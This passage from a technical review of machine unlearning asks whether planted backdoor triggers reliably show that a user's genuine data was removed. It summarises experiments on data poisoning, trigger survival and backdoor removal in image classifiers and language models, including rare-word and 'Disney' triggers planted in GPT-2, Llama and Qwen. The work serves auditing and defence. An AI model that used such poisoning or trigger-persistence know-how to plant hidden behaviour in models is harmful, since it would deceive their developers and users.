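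They sort the forget set by this score and compare the unlearned model with the retrained one in each group. The top 20%, which they treat as memorised, forms four groups of 5%, and the remaining 80% forms one large group. This grouped evaluation can expose failures that an average hides. The table shows accuracy on a departing client's images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when the clients held different mixtures of classes:

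| Model | Whole forget set | Most memorised 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 61.30% | 21.74% |
| FedMemPrune | 60.37% | 27.25% |
| FedOSD | 61.53% | 56.09% |
| Method of Halimi and colleagues | 64.08% | 50.87% |

FedOSD, which raises the loss on the forget set while trying to protect the other clients' data, came within a quarter of a percentage point of the retrained model on the whole forget set. On the most memorised images, it was 34 points too high. The method of Halimi and colleagues, which had brought the ASR on MNIST close to that of a retrained model, was 29 points too high on those images. The datasets and settings differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a method with a good trigger result can perform poorly on memorised genuine samples elsewhere. FedMemPrune, Wei and colleagues' own method, came closest to the retrained model. It resets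 the parameters that matter least to the remaining clients, then fine-tunes the model on their data.

The grouping exaggerates the gaps somewhat. A sample enters the top group partly because the retrained models happened to get it wrong, which lowers their accuracy on that group. If the same models are also the standard for comparison, as seems to be the case, a newly retrained model would probably do a little better on the group than they do. The comparison on the whole forget set does not have this problem.

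The results for evenly divided data need more caution. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model classified 90.31% of the deleted images correctly but only 74.79% of test images. It should have trained on neither set, so the two figures should be similar. One explanation is that the clients' datasets shared images. If each of ten clients independently drew 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, the other nine would hold copies of about 61% of the departing client's images. A model that classified all of those copies correctly, and the rest as accurately as test images, would score about 90%, which matches the reported figure. Some of the "overlap" in these experiments may therefore consist of exact duplicates.

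### Fine-tuning with and without overlap

Wei and colleagues then varied how similar the clients' data was. They divided CIFAR-10 among the clients with a parameter α. A large α gives every client a similar mixture of classes, and a small one makes the mixtures very different. After removing a client, they fine-tuned the model on the remaining clients' data without any other unlearning step and compared it with a retrained model:

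| Overlap between clients | Most memorised 5%, fine-tuned | Most memorised 5%, retrained | Whole forget set, fine-tuned | Whole forget set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (α = 10) | 100.00% | 7.00% | 99.60% | 77.76% |
| Moderate (α = 1) | 100.00% | 15.07% | 97.73% | 74.19% |
| Slight (α = 0.1) | 92.79% | 48.39% | 56.41% | 41.30% |
| None (one class per client) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

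When overlap was heavy, fine-tuning barely changed the model's answers to the deleted images. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set was close to its test accuracy of 78.59%, as expected for images it had never trained on. This comparison therefore shows no sign of the duplicates suspected above. The 22-point gap on the whole forget set is strong evidence that the deleted client's data still influenced the fine-tuned model.

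If the heavy-overlap figures held for the user's 50 untouched photographs, the model would classify about 39 correctly after retraining and 50 after fine-tuning. About eight of the 11 extra correct answers would come from the ten most memorised photographs, and most of the other photographs would get the same result from both models. Fifty photographs from one person may not follow the pattern of a whole client's data.

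The result without overlap is much less informative. When each class belongs to a single client, removing the client removes every example of that class, so a retrained model never learns to predict it and its accuracy on the forget set has to be about 0%. The models also barely worked, with test accuracies between 13% and 16% on a ten-class problem. The fine-tuned model may have stopped predicting one label while keeping much of what it had learned about the images.

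Removing a whole class is not always so easy. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to remove the class "aquarium fish" from a model trained on 100 classes, four of which were other kinds of fish. Fine-tuning on the other 99 classes preserved the model's accuracy but removed little of the deleted class, even though none of the remaining samples had its label. This may be because the model still needed many of the same features to recognize the other fish.

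### A planted forget set beside an ordinary one

A further experiment by Wei and colleagues provides the most direct evidence about triggers. They trained two federated models on CIFAR-10, each with ten clients. In one, the client that later left had ordinary images, and in the other it had a backdoored dataset. They then fine-tuned both models on the other nine clients' data and tracked accuracy on the departing client's dataset.

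Accuracy fell only slightly on the ordinary dataset but quickly on the backdoored dataset, where it presumably measures how many images still receive their planted labels. Wei and colleagues present the results as curves without listing final percentages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

One objection is that the two curves measure different things. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards correct labels, so it should lower accuracy on a set with false labels and maintain accuracy on a set with correct ones, even if it affects both sets' influence equally. Comparing each curve with a retrained model's accuracy largely answers this objection. A retrained model would rarely give the planted labels, so the backdoored curve moved towards the retrained model's level. On the ordinary images, retrained models scored about 80%, while the fine-tuned model dropped only slightly from nearly 100%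 and stayed well above them.

The experiment used two separate models, whereas in the running example the user's planted and untouched photographs are in the same model. It also tested only fine-tuning. Other methods act on the forget set directly and may narrow the gap or reverse it. Still, this one counterexample shows that losing the trigger does not guarantee that genuine samples have been removed. A benchmark that scored only the trigger would have rated plain fine-tuning a success, even though fine-tuning had barely changed how the model treated an ordinary client's data.

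### Why the trigger can give way first

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the retain set, which shares features with the genuine samples but conflicts with the backdoored data. Training on the retain set therefore keeps reinforcing the model's answers to the genuine samples, but not its answers to the backdoored data.

Unlike genuine images, planted samples have wrong labels, and this conflict with the other data matters as much as the lack of support from it. By the definition above, planted samples are extremely memorised, since a retrained model would almost never give their labels. If a lack of overlap made samples easy to forget, the most memorised genuine images should have been easy to forget too. Yet in the experiment with slight overlap, the fine-tuned model still classified 92.79% of those images correctly, compared with 52.44% of the least memorised 80%.

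No retained photograph contradicts the trigger rule directly, because none contains the four pixels. A simplified model shows how the conflict can still work. Suppose the classifier chooses between "ship" and "cat" with the score

score = b · trigger − a · cat features

A positive score means "ship" and a negative score means "cat". Each feature equals 1 if it is present and 0 if not. With a = 2 and b = 5, a cat with the four pixels scores 3, so the model labels it "ship". An ordinary cat scores −2, so the model still labels it "cat".

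The company now fine-tunes this model on retained photographs. The trigger feature is 0 in all of them, so the training leaves b at 5. But training on the retained cats can increase a, because a larger a makes the model more confident in their correct label. Once a passes 5, the score for a cat with the four pixels turns negative and the model stops giving the planted answer. The trigger's weight is still 5, while in a retrained model it would be about 0.

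Fine-tuning affects an untouched cat photograph differently. It makes the model more confident that the photograph shows a cat, which is also its label in the forget set. If the model recognises one unusual cat by the pattern of a blanket, the retained photographs may not contradict the link between that pattern and the label, so the link can survive and continue to produce the correct answer.

In a real network, the trigger and the cat features share parameters, so training on cats may also change b. Many training procedures also shrink parameters that are unused on the training data. But the example shows that a model can stop giving the planted answer while keeping much of the planted rule. This may be why Zhu, Wei and colleagues could revive most backdoors in defended models so quickly.

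*SMS* makes a related argument from information content. Unlearning a backdoor only has to break a narrow shortcut from the trigger to a wrong label, and a label chosen from ten classes carries at most about 3.3 bits, far less than the image itself. A method could therefore plausibly remove the shortcut and leave most other traces of the data in place, though this does not show how much any particular method removes.

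Memorised details seem to rely more on parameters that the retain set seldom uses, which would help to explain why training on that set leaves them intact. Wei and colleagues reset about 5% of a model's parameters, choosing those that mattered least to the remaining clients. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 29.60% on the most memorised tenth of the forget set and to 52.37% on the least memorised 60%. Resetting parameters that were important for the forget set lowered accuracy more evenly across the two groups.

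### How quickly models learn triggers

Researchers who design backdoor defences have also found differences between planted and clean samples during the original training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared the average loss on each under nine attacks. Under all nine, the loss on the planted samples fell much faster in the first few passes over the data, and for all but three it was almost zero after two passes. Learning one repeated pattern is easier than learning what distinguishes ten kinds of object.

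*BackdoorBench* (2024), a broad comparison of attacks and defences, confirmed this tendency in most cases but found exceptions for BadNets, the attack whose trigger, a few bright pixels, is most like the user's. In those cases, the loss on the planted samples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the model ended up with a high ASR.

The two groups also overlap, despite their different averages. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) found that after training, some clean samples had losses as low as those of planted samples. A fixed threshold on the loss therefore could not separate the groups, even though planted samples were generally easier to learn. In most of the paper's experiments, 10% of the training data was planted, compared with 0.1% in the running example if the company trained on 50,000 photographs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* and *BackdoorBench*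 both report that models learn the trigger faster when the planted share is higher, so the gap in learning speed between planted and clean samples may be smaller for a single user's trigger.

What a model retains depends on what later training data reinforces, so fast learning does not imply fast forgetting. For example, a model learns typical dog photographs quickly and still classifies them correctly after further training on other dogs.

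Further training affects triggers to varying degrees. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a small clean dataset can remove a conventional backdoor while preserving ordinary accuracy, although the paper's own method plants backdoors that resist fine-tuning. In the experiment by Sommer and colleagues, however, brief further training on clean photographs lowered the ASR only slightly. The amount of data, the learning rate and the strength of the trigger could all contribute to this difference. A user therefore can't assume that a trigger will always disappear before the influence of the genuine samples does, or use the time it took to disappear to estimate how much of that influence remains.

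### What makes genuine samples hard to remove

Studies of ordinary forget sets confirm that some are much harder to unlearn than others. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) measures entanglement, which is how closely the forget and retain sets mix in the model's internal representation. It compares divisions of the data with low, medium and high entanglement. Every unlearning algorithm it tests does worse when entanglement is high.

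A planted forget set is probably at the easy end of this scale. When Zhao and Wressnegger trained a model to specialise in the planted data, planted and clean samples formed separate clusters in its internal representation. A user's ordinary dog photographs would be mixed in with everyone else's dog photographs. Forgetting triggers would then be an easier test for an algorithm than forgetting those ordinary photographs, which is what matters to the user.

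High entanglement also creates a trade-off between forgetting the deleted class and staying accurate on the retained ones. In the experiment with aquarium fish, four stronger methods brought accuracy on the deleted class very low but also reduced accuracy on retained classes, particularly the other fish. The trade-off is not inevitable, since *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* proposes an algorithm that reached 0% on the deleted class with little damage to the retained ones. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found a similar side effect in language models, where unlearning typical texts also weakened the model's memory of similar texts in the training set but had no significant effect on similar texts outside it. A company that wants to keep its model accurate therefore has a reason to stop unlearning early when the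 data is highly entangled. It has less reason to stop early with a trigger, because removing a learned rule about four white pixels need not harm any retained class.

The evidence on memorisation is less consistent. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* found that most algorithms did better on forget sets that the model had memorised less, since those sets had influenced the model less. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* found only a weak link between how well a model had memorised texts and how hard they were to unlearn when it had trained on them once, but a strong link when the texts were repeated many times.

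*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reports the opposite. It added random noise to the training inputs so that the network had to memorise more of each input's peculiarities, then started to unlearn a tenth of the training set. The more noise it added, the faster the loss on this forget set rose. The study attributes this to memorised samples having little in common with the others, which makes the model's fit to them easy to disturb.

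These findings can be compatible because they come from different measures of success. A fast rise in loss shows that a method can quickly disturb the model's answers to the deleted samples, but not that those answers now resemble a retrained model's. For a typical dog photograph, the original model's answer is already close to the retrained model's, so the method has little to change. For a heavily memorised one, the loss may rise easily, but the method has to change the answer much more and stop at the right point.

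Whether models recall entangled facts more or less often after unlearning can depend on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) studied facts in language models and scored how strongly each was connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that overrides the model's answers with other text, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After a method that raises the loss on the forget set, the correlation became negative. The proposed explanation is that connected facts share parameters, so raising the loss on one also damages the others.

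The same ASR can therefore occur with different amounts of influence from the genuine samples, depending on the method and the data. To use a trigger as a proxy for that influence, one would have to calibrate it for each combination by comparing how the unlearned model and a retrained one behave on the genuine samples. Anyone who can make that comparison can use it directly and does not need the trigger.

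### What a trigger can still expose

A model learns the planted answer from almost nothing in its training data except the triggered samples, so the trigger is a clear signal of their influence. The same lack of overlap makes it a poor proxy for the influence of ordinary samples.

By a rough calculation, one planted answer provides as much evidence that a company kept the data as about ten correct answers to untouched photographs. In Athena's CIFAR-10 experiment, the planted answer appeared 95.67% of the time with the data kept and 7.75% without it, so it is about 12 times as likely if the company kept the data. In the heavy-overlap experiment, a model that still contained the deleted client's influence classified 99.60% of the client's images correctly, against 77.76% for a retrained model, so a correct answer is only about 1.3 times as likely if the influence remains. These figures come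 from different models, and a wrong answer to an untouched photograph would be strong evidence that the influence is gone. Even so, a user with few queries would have reason to want a trigger.

The signal is most useful against a company that did nothing. If the ASR was 95% before the request and is still 95% afterwards, the company has not removed the planted photographs. Those were part of the forget set, so the company has failed to comply, whatever happened to the other 50. Unless the company singled out the planted photographs, the unchanged ASR also suggests that the other 50 still influence the model. This inference is stronger if the company relied on fine-tuning, which tends to weaken a trigger before it weakens the influence of ordinary photographs.

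A baseline ASR makes it more likely, but does not establish, that the influence of the untouched photographs is gone. Suppose the user considers three possibilities equally likely: the company did nothing, it retrained without all 100 photographs, or it used a method that removed the trigger response but left the influence of the untouched photographs. A reliable test that finds no planted response practically rules out the first possibility. The other two would both produce this result, so the probability that the influence of the untouched photographs is gone rises from one in three to about one in two. Further queries with the trigger cannot raise it more, but reliable evidence that the company retrains its models for every deletion could, because it would rule out the third possibility.

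## Can planted data survive when other tests say it is gone?

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning weakened a backdoor quickly but left most of the influence of ordinary images in place. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) present evidence that a trigger can sometimes outlast the influence of the data around it. They tried eight approximate unlearning methods on deliberately altered training samples. No method removed every kind of alteration, although most had looked effective under a standard membership inference test.

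Researchers call such altered samples "poisons". Planted samples with a trigger are one kind, and only one of the study's four attacks used a trigger.

### Four kinds of poison

An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's accuracy on all inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose parameters θ_low that classify badly, then altered 750 to 1,250 CIFAR-10 images so that the training gradients cancelled out at that point:

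∇L(clean images; θ_low) + ∇L(altered images; θ_low) ≈ 0

Training stops where the gradient is zero, so it can settle on the bad parameters. The attack had no limit on how much it could change the images. This made it unrealistic but gave the unlearning methods a large effect to remove.

A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one photograph, which the attacker never alters. The version in this study, Witches' Brew, faintly alters training images from another class but keeps their correct labels. These changes steer training towards parameters that put the chosen photograph in that class. The attack creates no pattern that could be added to other photographs to get the same result. It failed for 71% of the photographs tried, so those cases could not be used to judge unlearning.

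Pawelczyk and colleagues used only one trigger, in a language task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They chose the word "Disney" as the trigger and altered the labels of the 355 training reviews, out of 25,000, that already contained it.

Gaussian poisoning adds random noise to some training samples without changing their labels. The model's accuracy hardly changes, and no input triggers a special answer. The noise leaves only a statistical trace. Someone who kept a copy of the noise can look for that trace.

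### How the Gaussian test works

Suppose an auditor adds a different noise pattern ξ to each of several hundred images, drawing every value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. A company trains on the noisy images. The auditor later takes a clean original x and computes g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient points in the direction of the small changes to the picture that would raise the loss fastest. The auditor then compares it with the noise:

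I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

The inner product ⟨g, ξ⟩ multiplies g and ξ value by value and adds the results. If the model never trained on the noise ξ, g doesn't depend on it. The inner product is then a weighted sum of independent normal values, with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖g‖, so I follows a standard normal distribution. The auditor therefore knows, without needing a retrained model, that the expected value of I after true removal is exactly 0.

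A model that trained on x + ξ tends to have a lower loss at x + ξ than at x. Moving from the clean picture towards the noisy one therefore lowers the loss, which makes I negative on average. In one example with 750 noisy CIFAR-10 images, the average I was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 afterwards, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise. The standard error of an average over 750 images is 1/√750, or about 0.037, so the value after unlearning was still more than six standard errors from 0 and much of the trace remained.

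The trace in any one image is tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an average of −0.346 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.006 between the noise and the gradient. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set a threshold on I that wrongly flagged 1% of fresh noise patterns, it correctly flagged only 2.8% of the patterns the model had trained on. The test is convincing because it combines hundreds of these weak signals.

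The standard membership inference test, which flags samples with a low loss, did worse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it barely distinguished training samples from others even before unlearning, so an auditor could have mistaken its similarly weak results afterwards for successful removal. Stronger versions exist, but they usually require training hundreds of additional models. The Gaussian test needs only one training run, though it requires access to the model's gradients, which a user who can only send queries does not have.

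### What the unlearning methods left behind

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2 for 10 passes over the film reviews. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data. Each unlearning method was given the complete list of poisoned samples and could use up to 10% of the original training computation, or ten passes over the images and one over the reviews.

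The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with noise in 1.5% of the images or indiscriminate poisons in 2.5%. The detection rate is the share of noise patterns identified at a false-positive rate of 1%, so true removal would lower it to 1%.

| Method | Accuracy, noise | Detection rate, noise | Accuracy, indiscriminate poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 90.2% | 2.8% | 86.7% |
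| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 90.2% | 2.7% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last three layers | 88.8% | 2.6% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning with random noise in each update | 87.3% | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| Raising the loss on the poisons | 62.1% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Raising it while fine-tuning on the retain set | 85.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Full retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% | 89.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning recovered about 87% of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate poisons but left the noise trace unchanged. Adding noise to the updates weakened that trace the most, but it reduced the model's accuracy to chance in the indiscriminate case. A benchmark with only one of these poisons would have ranked the methods quite differently depending on which one it used.

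The other two methods also fell short. SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original on the forget set and resemble it elsewhere. The study's text describes SCRUB as a complete failure against indiscriminate poisons, but the study's results show accuracy rising from 69.6% to 84.2%. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens parameters that are unusually important for the forget set, didn't remove the Gaussian trace at any setting that kept the model usable.

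The noise results for GPT-2 are less informative. When 1.5% of the reviews were noisy, the test identified only 11.9% of the noise patterns before unlearning, at a false-positive rate of 10%. Guessing would identify about 10%, so the test can show little about whether an unlearning method helped.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tried six of the eight methods on the "Disney" backdoor, and none removed it. This is direct evidence that a trigger can survive unlearning, but it comes from one word, one model and 58 test reviews. One of the six methods, retraining the last three layers, also left GPT-2 unable to label any ordinary reviews correctly, so its failure is weak evidence of how the backdoor would fare in a working model.

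### The size and direction of the change

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisons move a model's parameters further than ordinary samples do, and that approximate methods cannot undo the move within their computing budget. To test this, they trained logistic regression on image features from a ResNet-18. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so the effect of removing samples is easy to measure. Removing 384 poisoned images moved that solution much further than removing 384 random clean ones.

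The experiment covered indiscriminate and targeted poisons but not triggers or Gaussian noise. Noise that barely affects a model's accuracy may not change its parameters much, so the size of the change alone may not explain why the noise trace persists. A large change isn't necessarily hard to reverse, since fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate poisons.

Their other explanation concerns the direction of the change. Consider a linear model with weights w, trained to minimise squared error. One step of fine-tuning on the retained samples changes the weights as follows:

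w_new = w − η · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the retained inputs and their correct outputs, and η is the step size. Each step changes w by a weighted sum of the retained inputs. If the poisons pushed w in a direction v at right angles to all those inputs, then v·w_new = v·w, so no amount of fine-tuning can undo the push.

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 artificial samples that had 1,000 features each. Fifty features had a variance of 1 and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001, so training on clean samples corrects an error in one of the 950 about 10,000 times more slowly than an error in one of the 50. They added 1,000 indiscriminate poisons and found that the gradients on clean samples were almost at right angles to the correction the model needed. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean samples. They chose that number to move the model as far as the poisons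 did, so that the size of the shift could not explain the result.

This experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is, because the data was designed to have 950 nearly empty directions. It is also in tension with the CIFAR-10 results, where fine-tuning on clean images worked well against the same kind of poison. A deep network may recover its accuracy without returning to the parameters it would have had if it had never been trained on the poisons, much as the simplified ship-and-cat classifier stopped giving the planted answer while its trigger weight stayed the same.

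### When some planted samples go unnoticed

Those eight methods received a complete list of the poisons. A company that discovers an attack usually finds only some of the poisons. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They planted a BadNets trigger of a few white pixels in 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled all 500 as the same class. They gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of these images and measured how many triggered test images the resulting model classified correctly.

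Retraining from scratch without the known images did not help when fewer than 80% of the planted images were known, and even 80% was not enough. The model could still learn the backdoor from the remaining 100 images, which is consistent with the threshold Sommer and colleagues saw when they removed planted samples at random. Fine-tuning and SCRUB also did poorly, because both train on a retain set that still contains planted images.

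SSD succeeded with only 50 of the 500 images. For each parameter θᵢ, it calculates an importance ratio:

rᵢ = sensitivity of the loss on the forget set to θᵢ / sensitivity of the loss on the other data to θᵢ

If rᵢ exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the parameter in proportion to the ratio. Fifty images are enough to find the parameters that link the white pixels to the wrong class, and weakening those parameters disables the trigger for the other 450 images. However, accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. Schoepf and Foster (2024) later refined the method in *Potion* and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% in their own tests.

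SSD failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs instead of planting a trigger. With the trigger, a few parameters had importance ratios of around 800, but with the swapped labels no ratio reached 200. The trigger's effect was concentrated in a few parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. This may also be why SSD failed against Gaussian noise, since each noisy image has its own pattern and the model has no common rule to store.

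*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) organizes these observations along two dimensions. One is the share of corrupted samples that the developer has found. The other is regularity, or how much the corrupted samples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, swapped cat and dog labels have medium regularity, and a trigger has high regularity. On CIFAR-10, Potion did well on triggers and failed on random wrong labels. A method that stores the peculiarities of individual samples in separate neurons, then switches those neurons off, had the opposite results.

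Regularity makes a trigger easy to locate in the first stage of removal, because many samples use the same few parameters. It also makes the trigger easy to relearn in the second stage, because the model can learn the rule from a few overlooked samples and apply it to every image with the pattern. By contrast, an overlooked image with a random wrong label mostly affects the model's answer to that image.

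Schoepf and colleagues propose REM, a method based on the assumption that overlooked samples will reteach the corruption. REM first uses the known samples to suppress the corruption, then adds extra neurons and continues training on all the data. It steers the corruption into the extra neurons, which are then deleted. With half of the triggered images known, REM reduced the share of corrupted images that the model gave the planted label from 99% to about 10%.

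### Tracing poisons from a wrong answer

A developer can also work backwards from a wrong answer to the training samples that caused it. Influence functions estimate how much each training sample z contributed to the loss on a test input z′:

Infl(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

H describes the curvature of the training loss. In principle, the poisons should have the most extreme scores, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Delta-Influence* that two leading versions of the technique often fail to identify them. Their method changes the label of the misclassified test image, blurs or rotates the image, and recalculates every score. The scores of poisons fall consistently under these changes, while those of clean samples show no clear trend.

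Retraining without the samples flagged by this method reduced the attacks' success rate to below 5% in all six main tests, compared with three of six for the best alternatives. The share of planted images that could be missed without preserving the backdoor depended on the trigger. A BadNets patch could stop working before the developer had found every planted image, but a faint trigger spread across the whole picture kept working unless nearly all of them were removed.

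With Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisons that the method had flagged ended the attack, but removing the other 80.6% left it fully effective. Li and colleagues conclude that a few of the poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. However, only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisons. If the method found 97 of the 500 poisons, it also discarded some 2,800 clean images, while the comparison discarded none. Some of those clean images may have contributed to the attack. A fair control would remove only the flagged clean images.

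In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning without the flagged images worked about as well as retraining, even against Witches' Brew. This appears to contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, in which fine-tuning usually failed against the same attack. The flagged images included many clean ones, and removing them could explain part of the difference, as could the training settings. A claim that a poison is "hard to unlearn" therefore means little unless it names the unlearning procedure.

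### Triggers in language models

Later studies test planted triggers in language models larger than GPT-2. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave Llama and Qwen models eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Some backdoors made the model switch to French or German, and others made it write in capitals or repeat a fixed sentence.

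They then continued training on clean text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and the ASR didn't fall. Next they ran the same number of steps with one of the triggers inserted into 1% of the texts, each followed by its ordinary continuation. This trained the model to ignore the trigger and largely suppressed its effect. The triggered texts directly contradicted the planted rule, whereas the clean text didn't contain the trigger, so training on it did little to change the model's response.

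*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that continued pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of planted backdoors. The backdoors all worked almost perfectly at the start, but how fast their ASR fell depended on how the developers had mixed the planted samples into the earlier data. Two triggers with the same initial ASR can therefore fade at different rates for reasons a user cannot see.

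Bouger and colleagues also found that teaching a model to ignore one trigger could disable others. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two capitalization backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. This transfer was strongest when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. All eight triggers were strings of three odd words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore any such string. *BackFlush (2026)* reports a related effect, in which adding and then removing auxiliary data eliminated backdoors already in a language model.

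This complicates the control with two triggers described earlier, in which a user asks a company to delete only one batch. If both responses disappear, the company may have targeted only the first trigger and suppressed the second by accident. The samples that taught the second trigger would still be in the training data, even though the user's test would show no response to it.

Suppression can also leave a trigger active in a form that the ASR misses. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this happens when a method raises the loss on planted samples. Let z_k be the model's score for class k, p_k the probability it gives to that class, and t the planted label. The gradients of the loss L are

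∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1

∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k

Raising the loss lowers the score for the planted label and raises the scores for all the others, especially the most likely of them, whether or not it is correct. A model that used to label a triggered sports article "business" may now label it "world news". The ASR for "business" is then zero, but the trigger still changes the answer. *RESTOR (2024)* found a similar problem with false facts planted in language models, where raising the loss often replaced one wrong answer with another. Negative preference optimisation, a more restrained method, restored the correct answers.

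SCRUB did poorly on CIFAR-10 but worked well when Goel and colleagues planted triggers in medical scans labelled as either cancerous or healthy. This may be because, with only two classes, moving a model away from the wrong label moves it towards the right one. A method that passes a trigger test on a two-class problem may therefore fail with ten classes.

### Easier or harder than genuine samples?

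These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Poisons known | Method | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, backdoored client | All | Fine-tuning | Planted labels | Faded quickly |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, noise | All | Fine-tuning | Noise in the gradients | Unchanged |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, "Disney" | All | Six methods | Planted answers | Remained |
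| Goel and colleagues, white pixels | Under 80% | Retraining | True labels | Backdoor remained |
| Goel and colleagues, white pixels | 10% | SSD | True labels | Backdoor removed, accuracy fell |
| Bouger and colleagues, rare words | None | Clean training | Planted answers | Unchanged |

The Gaussian result is the easiest to reconcile with the finding that triggers can vanish first. Noisy images keep their correct labels and share no pattern, so in both respects they resemble a user's untouched photographs more than the planted ones. The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that details of individual images can survive fine-tuning. It is weak evidence about triggers, so anyone who cites the study as proof that backdoors are hard to remove is relying mainly on the "Disney" experiment.

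The results for incomplete forget sets show a disadvantage of planted samples. If a company overlooks a fifth of a large group of photographs, the planted ones it missed may keep the trigger working, even though it has removed most of the genuine ones.

The removal method matters just as much. SSD and Potion are designed to find concentrated effects, so a trigger is an unusually favourable test for them. The success of fine-tuning depends on whether the new data conflicts with the planted rule. Photographs of cats conflicted with the image classifier's rule of labelling triggered cats as ships, but ordinary English text conflicted little with the language models' rule of switching to French.

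None of these studies removed triggered, noisy and untouched samples from the same model and compared each group with a retrained model. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that poisons can be harder to remove than a weak membership inference test suggests, but not that they are harder to remove than genuine samples. Planted samples are likely to be easier to remove than genuine ones when the company knows all of them, the removal method targets concentrated effects or trains on conflicting data, and the ASR is the only measurement. They can be harder to remove when enough of them stay in the training data to teach the model the trigger again, or when later training does not counteract it.

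## Can a test be tied to the genuine samples themselves?

Some researchers have designed tests that examine the genuine samples directly, instead of using a separate set of planted samples to infer whether the genuine ones were used or removed. These tests either alter the genuine samples slightly or leave them alone and look at how the model changes.

One check applies to all these designs. Let x be an untouched photograph from the forget set and y its correct label. The leftover influence on the model's answer is then

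gap(x) = | Pr[unlearned model gives y] − Pr[retrained model gives y] |

A retrained model recognises the dog in a raincoat with a probability of 0.10. If the company's unlearned model still recognises it with probability 0.95, the gap is 0.85. A test is tied to the genuine samples if its score gets worse as this gap grows. A user cannot compute the gap, but a researcher with a retrained model can, and can then check whether a score that is easier to compute worsens as the gap grows. None of the five studies below reports this comparison, although one contains enough data for a rough version.

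### A seed inside each genuine photograph

In the method that *SMS* proposes, the user adds a pattern called a seed to genuine samples and keeps their correct labels:

x_seeded = (1 − v) · x + v · s

Here x is the original photograph, s is the seed, such as a small picture of a digit, and v sets the strength of the seed at each pixel. The provider trains one network to both classify each picture and redraw it. Redrawing forces the network to learn the seed, which it could ignore if it only classified, because the seed doesn't help to tell dogs from ships.

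The user separately trains a small classifier to recognise the seed. To run the test, the user sends the model a seeded photograph and checks whether the redrawn copy contains the seed. The table shows how often the copy contained the seed when 0.6% of the training images carried seeds. The unlearning method was sharded retraining, which is exact and retrains only the affected sub-models. The last two columns show the success of a simple membership inference test.

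| Dataset | Seed found before removal | Seed found after removal | Membership inference before | Membership inference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 63.86% | 57.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.67% | 0% | 77.43% | 68.43% |
| CelebA | 95.38% | 3.41% | 58.37% | 53.93% |

The signal is much clearer than that of membership inference, but the provider has to cooperate from the start by training for the redrawing task and returning the redrawn pictures. Training took about 40% longer than without any test. The seed also has to be fairly visible. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 97.67% at full strength to 65.67% at a strength of 0.2, where the digit almost disappeared.

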